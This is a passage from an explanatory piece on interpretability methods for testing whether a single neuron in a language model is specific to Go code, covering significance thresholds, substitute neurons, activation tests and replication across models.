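A neuron's effect has to be about 5.3 standard errors above zero to meet this threshold. The invented Go neuron's effect is only 3.5 standard errors above zero, so it would fail. To pass with the same average effect, it would need about 450 tasks instead of 200. Even if the model had no true Go neurons, about 230 neurons would reach p = 0.0005 by chance.

The rank test can't meet this threshold, because it would need over nine million controls, about 20 times the number of feed-forward neurons in the model.

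A more practical approach is to screen every neuron on one set of programs, keep the best 20 and test only those on new programs. The threshold for each is then 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, which the Go neuron would pass. Gradient estimates can greatly reduce the compute needed for screening. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1B, all of which were among the top 35 in two different gradient rankings.

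Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used a looser threshold in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* to look for neurons in Llama-3-8B associated with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In each of the 32 layers, they took the 100 neurons that were most often influential for each word class, then kept those with p below 0.05. With up to 12,800 neurons to test, as many as 640 could pass by chance. They also checked the selected neurons as a group on new sentences, which can show that the group contains information about word classes but not which individual neurons belong in it.

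### Removing the neuron with its substitutes

Researchers also need to check whether other neurons compensate when the candidate is removed, which would mask its role. Gong and colleagues look for substitutes by measuring how much damage it does to remove each component, first in the intact model and then after removing the original components. A substitute is a component whose removal does much more damage the second time. On the task with Mary and John, this method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

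They tested attention heads, and a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons would be slower. A version that estimates the effects from gradients did almost as well on the heads, so it could provide a shortlist of neurons. The researchers can then remove the candidate and a likely substitute separately and together. The following rises in loss are also invented:

| Neurons removed | Rise in Go loss | Rise in Python loss |
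|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Substitute | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 6.0 | 12.0 |

If the neurons worked independently, removing both would raise the loss by 5.0 on Go and 1.0 on Python. It actually raises the loss by 6.0 on Go and 12.0 on Python. The candidate looked specific to Go when the researchers removed it alone, but it can evidently be important for Python too. They should check whether removing it alongside other neurons that cause equal damage when removed has the same effect, since a damaged model may simply be more fragile.

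It would still be unclear whether the candidate normally contributes to Python or does so only when the substitute is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early paper on compensation, raises the same difficulty about whether to attribute a model's output to the component that has the effect in the intact model or to those that take over after its removal.

### Activating the neuron in other code

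Removing a neuron shows what gets worse without it, but activating it where it is normally inactive can give a better idea of what it represents. For example, the researchers could set the candidate neuron to its typical value on Go code while the model completes a Python program.

If the neuron signals that the program is in Go, the model should become more likely to write Go words such as "func" and "nil". If it signals an unhandled error, the model should become more likely to check for an error, but write the check in correct Python. Removing the neuron could have given the same Go and Python results in either case.

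Researchers who set a neuron's activation should keep the value within the neuron's normal range and repeat the test on matched neurons. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a single neuron may carry only part of a signal and have too little effect on its own. That may be why Wu and colleagues could not induce a concept with one neuron.

### Repeating the test in other models

A neuron's number doesn't identify the same neuron in another training run, so to repeat the test, researchers have to look for a neuron that is active on the same tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such matches across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points. They found consistent counterparts in the other models for just 1 to 5% of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of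 neurons with such counterparts still had them at later points in training, and that removing these neurons significantly raised the loss.

Most neurons have no counterpart in a retrained version of the model, so failing to find one would only restrict a claim about a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B to that model, not refute it. Retraining a model of this size several times would be very expensive, so researchers would probably have to use smaller ones.

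### Which meaning each result supports

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The neuron is active in Go but not in matched programs in other languages, whatever their indentation and keywords | Response selectivity |
| Removing it harms Go much more than Python, C, Rust or English, and more selectively than removing matched neurons | Selective necessity |
| Removing it alone has no effect, but removing it with a substitute harms only Go | Selective necessity of the pair |
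| Removing it with substitutes reveals no role in other languages | Dedicated function, weakly |
| Activating it in Python makes the model write Go syntax and changes little else | Dedicated function, weakly |
| Neurons in other training runs give the same results | The same meaning as the original result, for more models |

The evidence for dedicated function stays weak because the claim covers every text the model could process. Suppose researchers check ten million random non-Go tokens and never find the neuron active. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about three in ten million non-Go tokens. But Llama 3's training data had roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the neuron could still have been active outside Go up to 4.5 million times during training, which is easily enough for a second function. Researchers are more likely to find one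 by searching a very large collection for the non-Go texts that activate the neuron most strongly than by checking another random sample.
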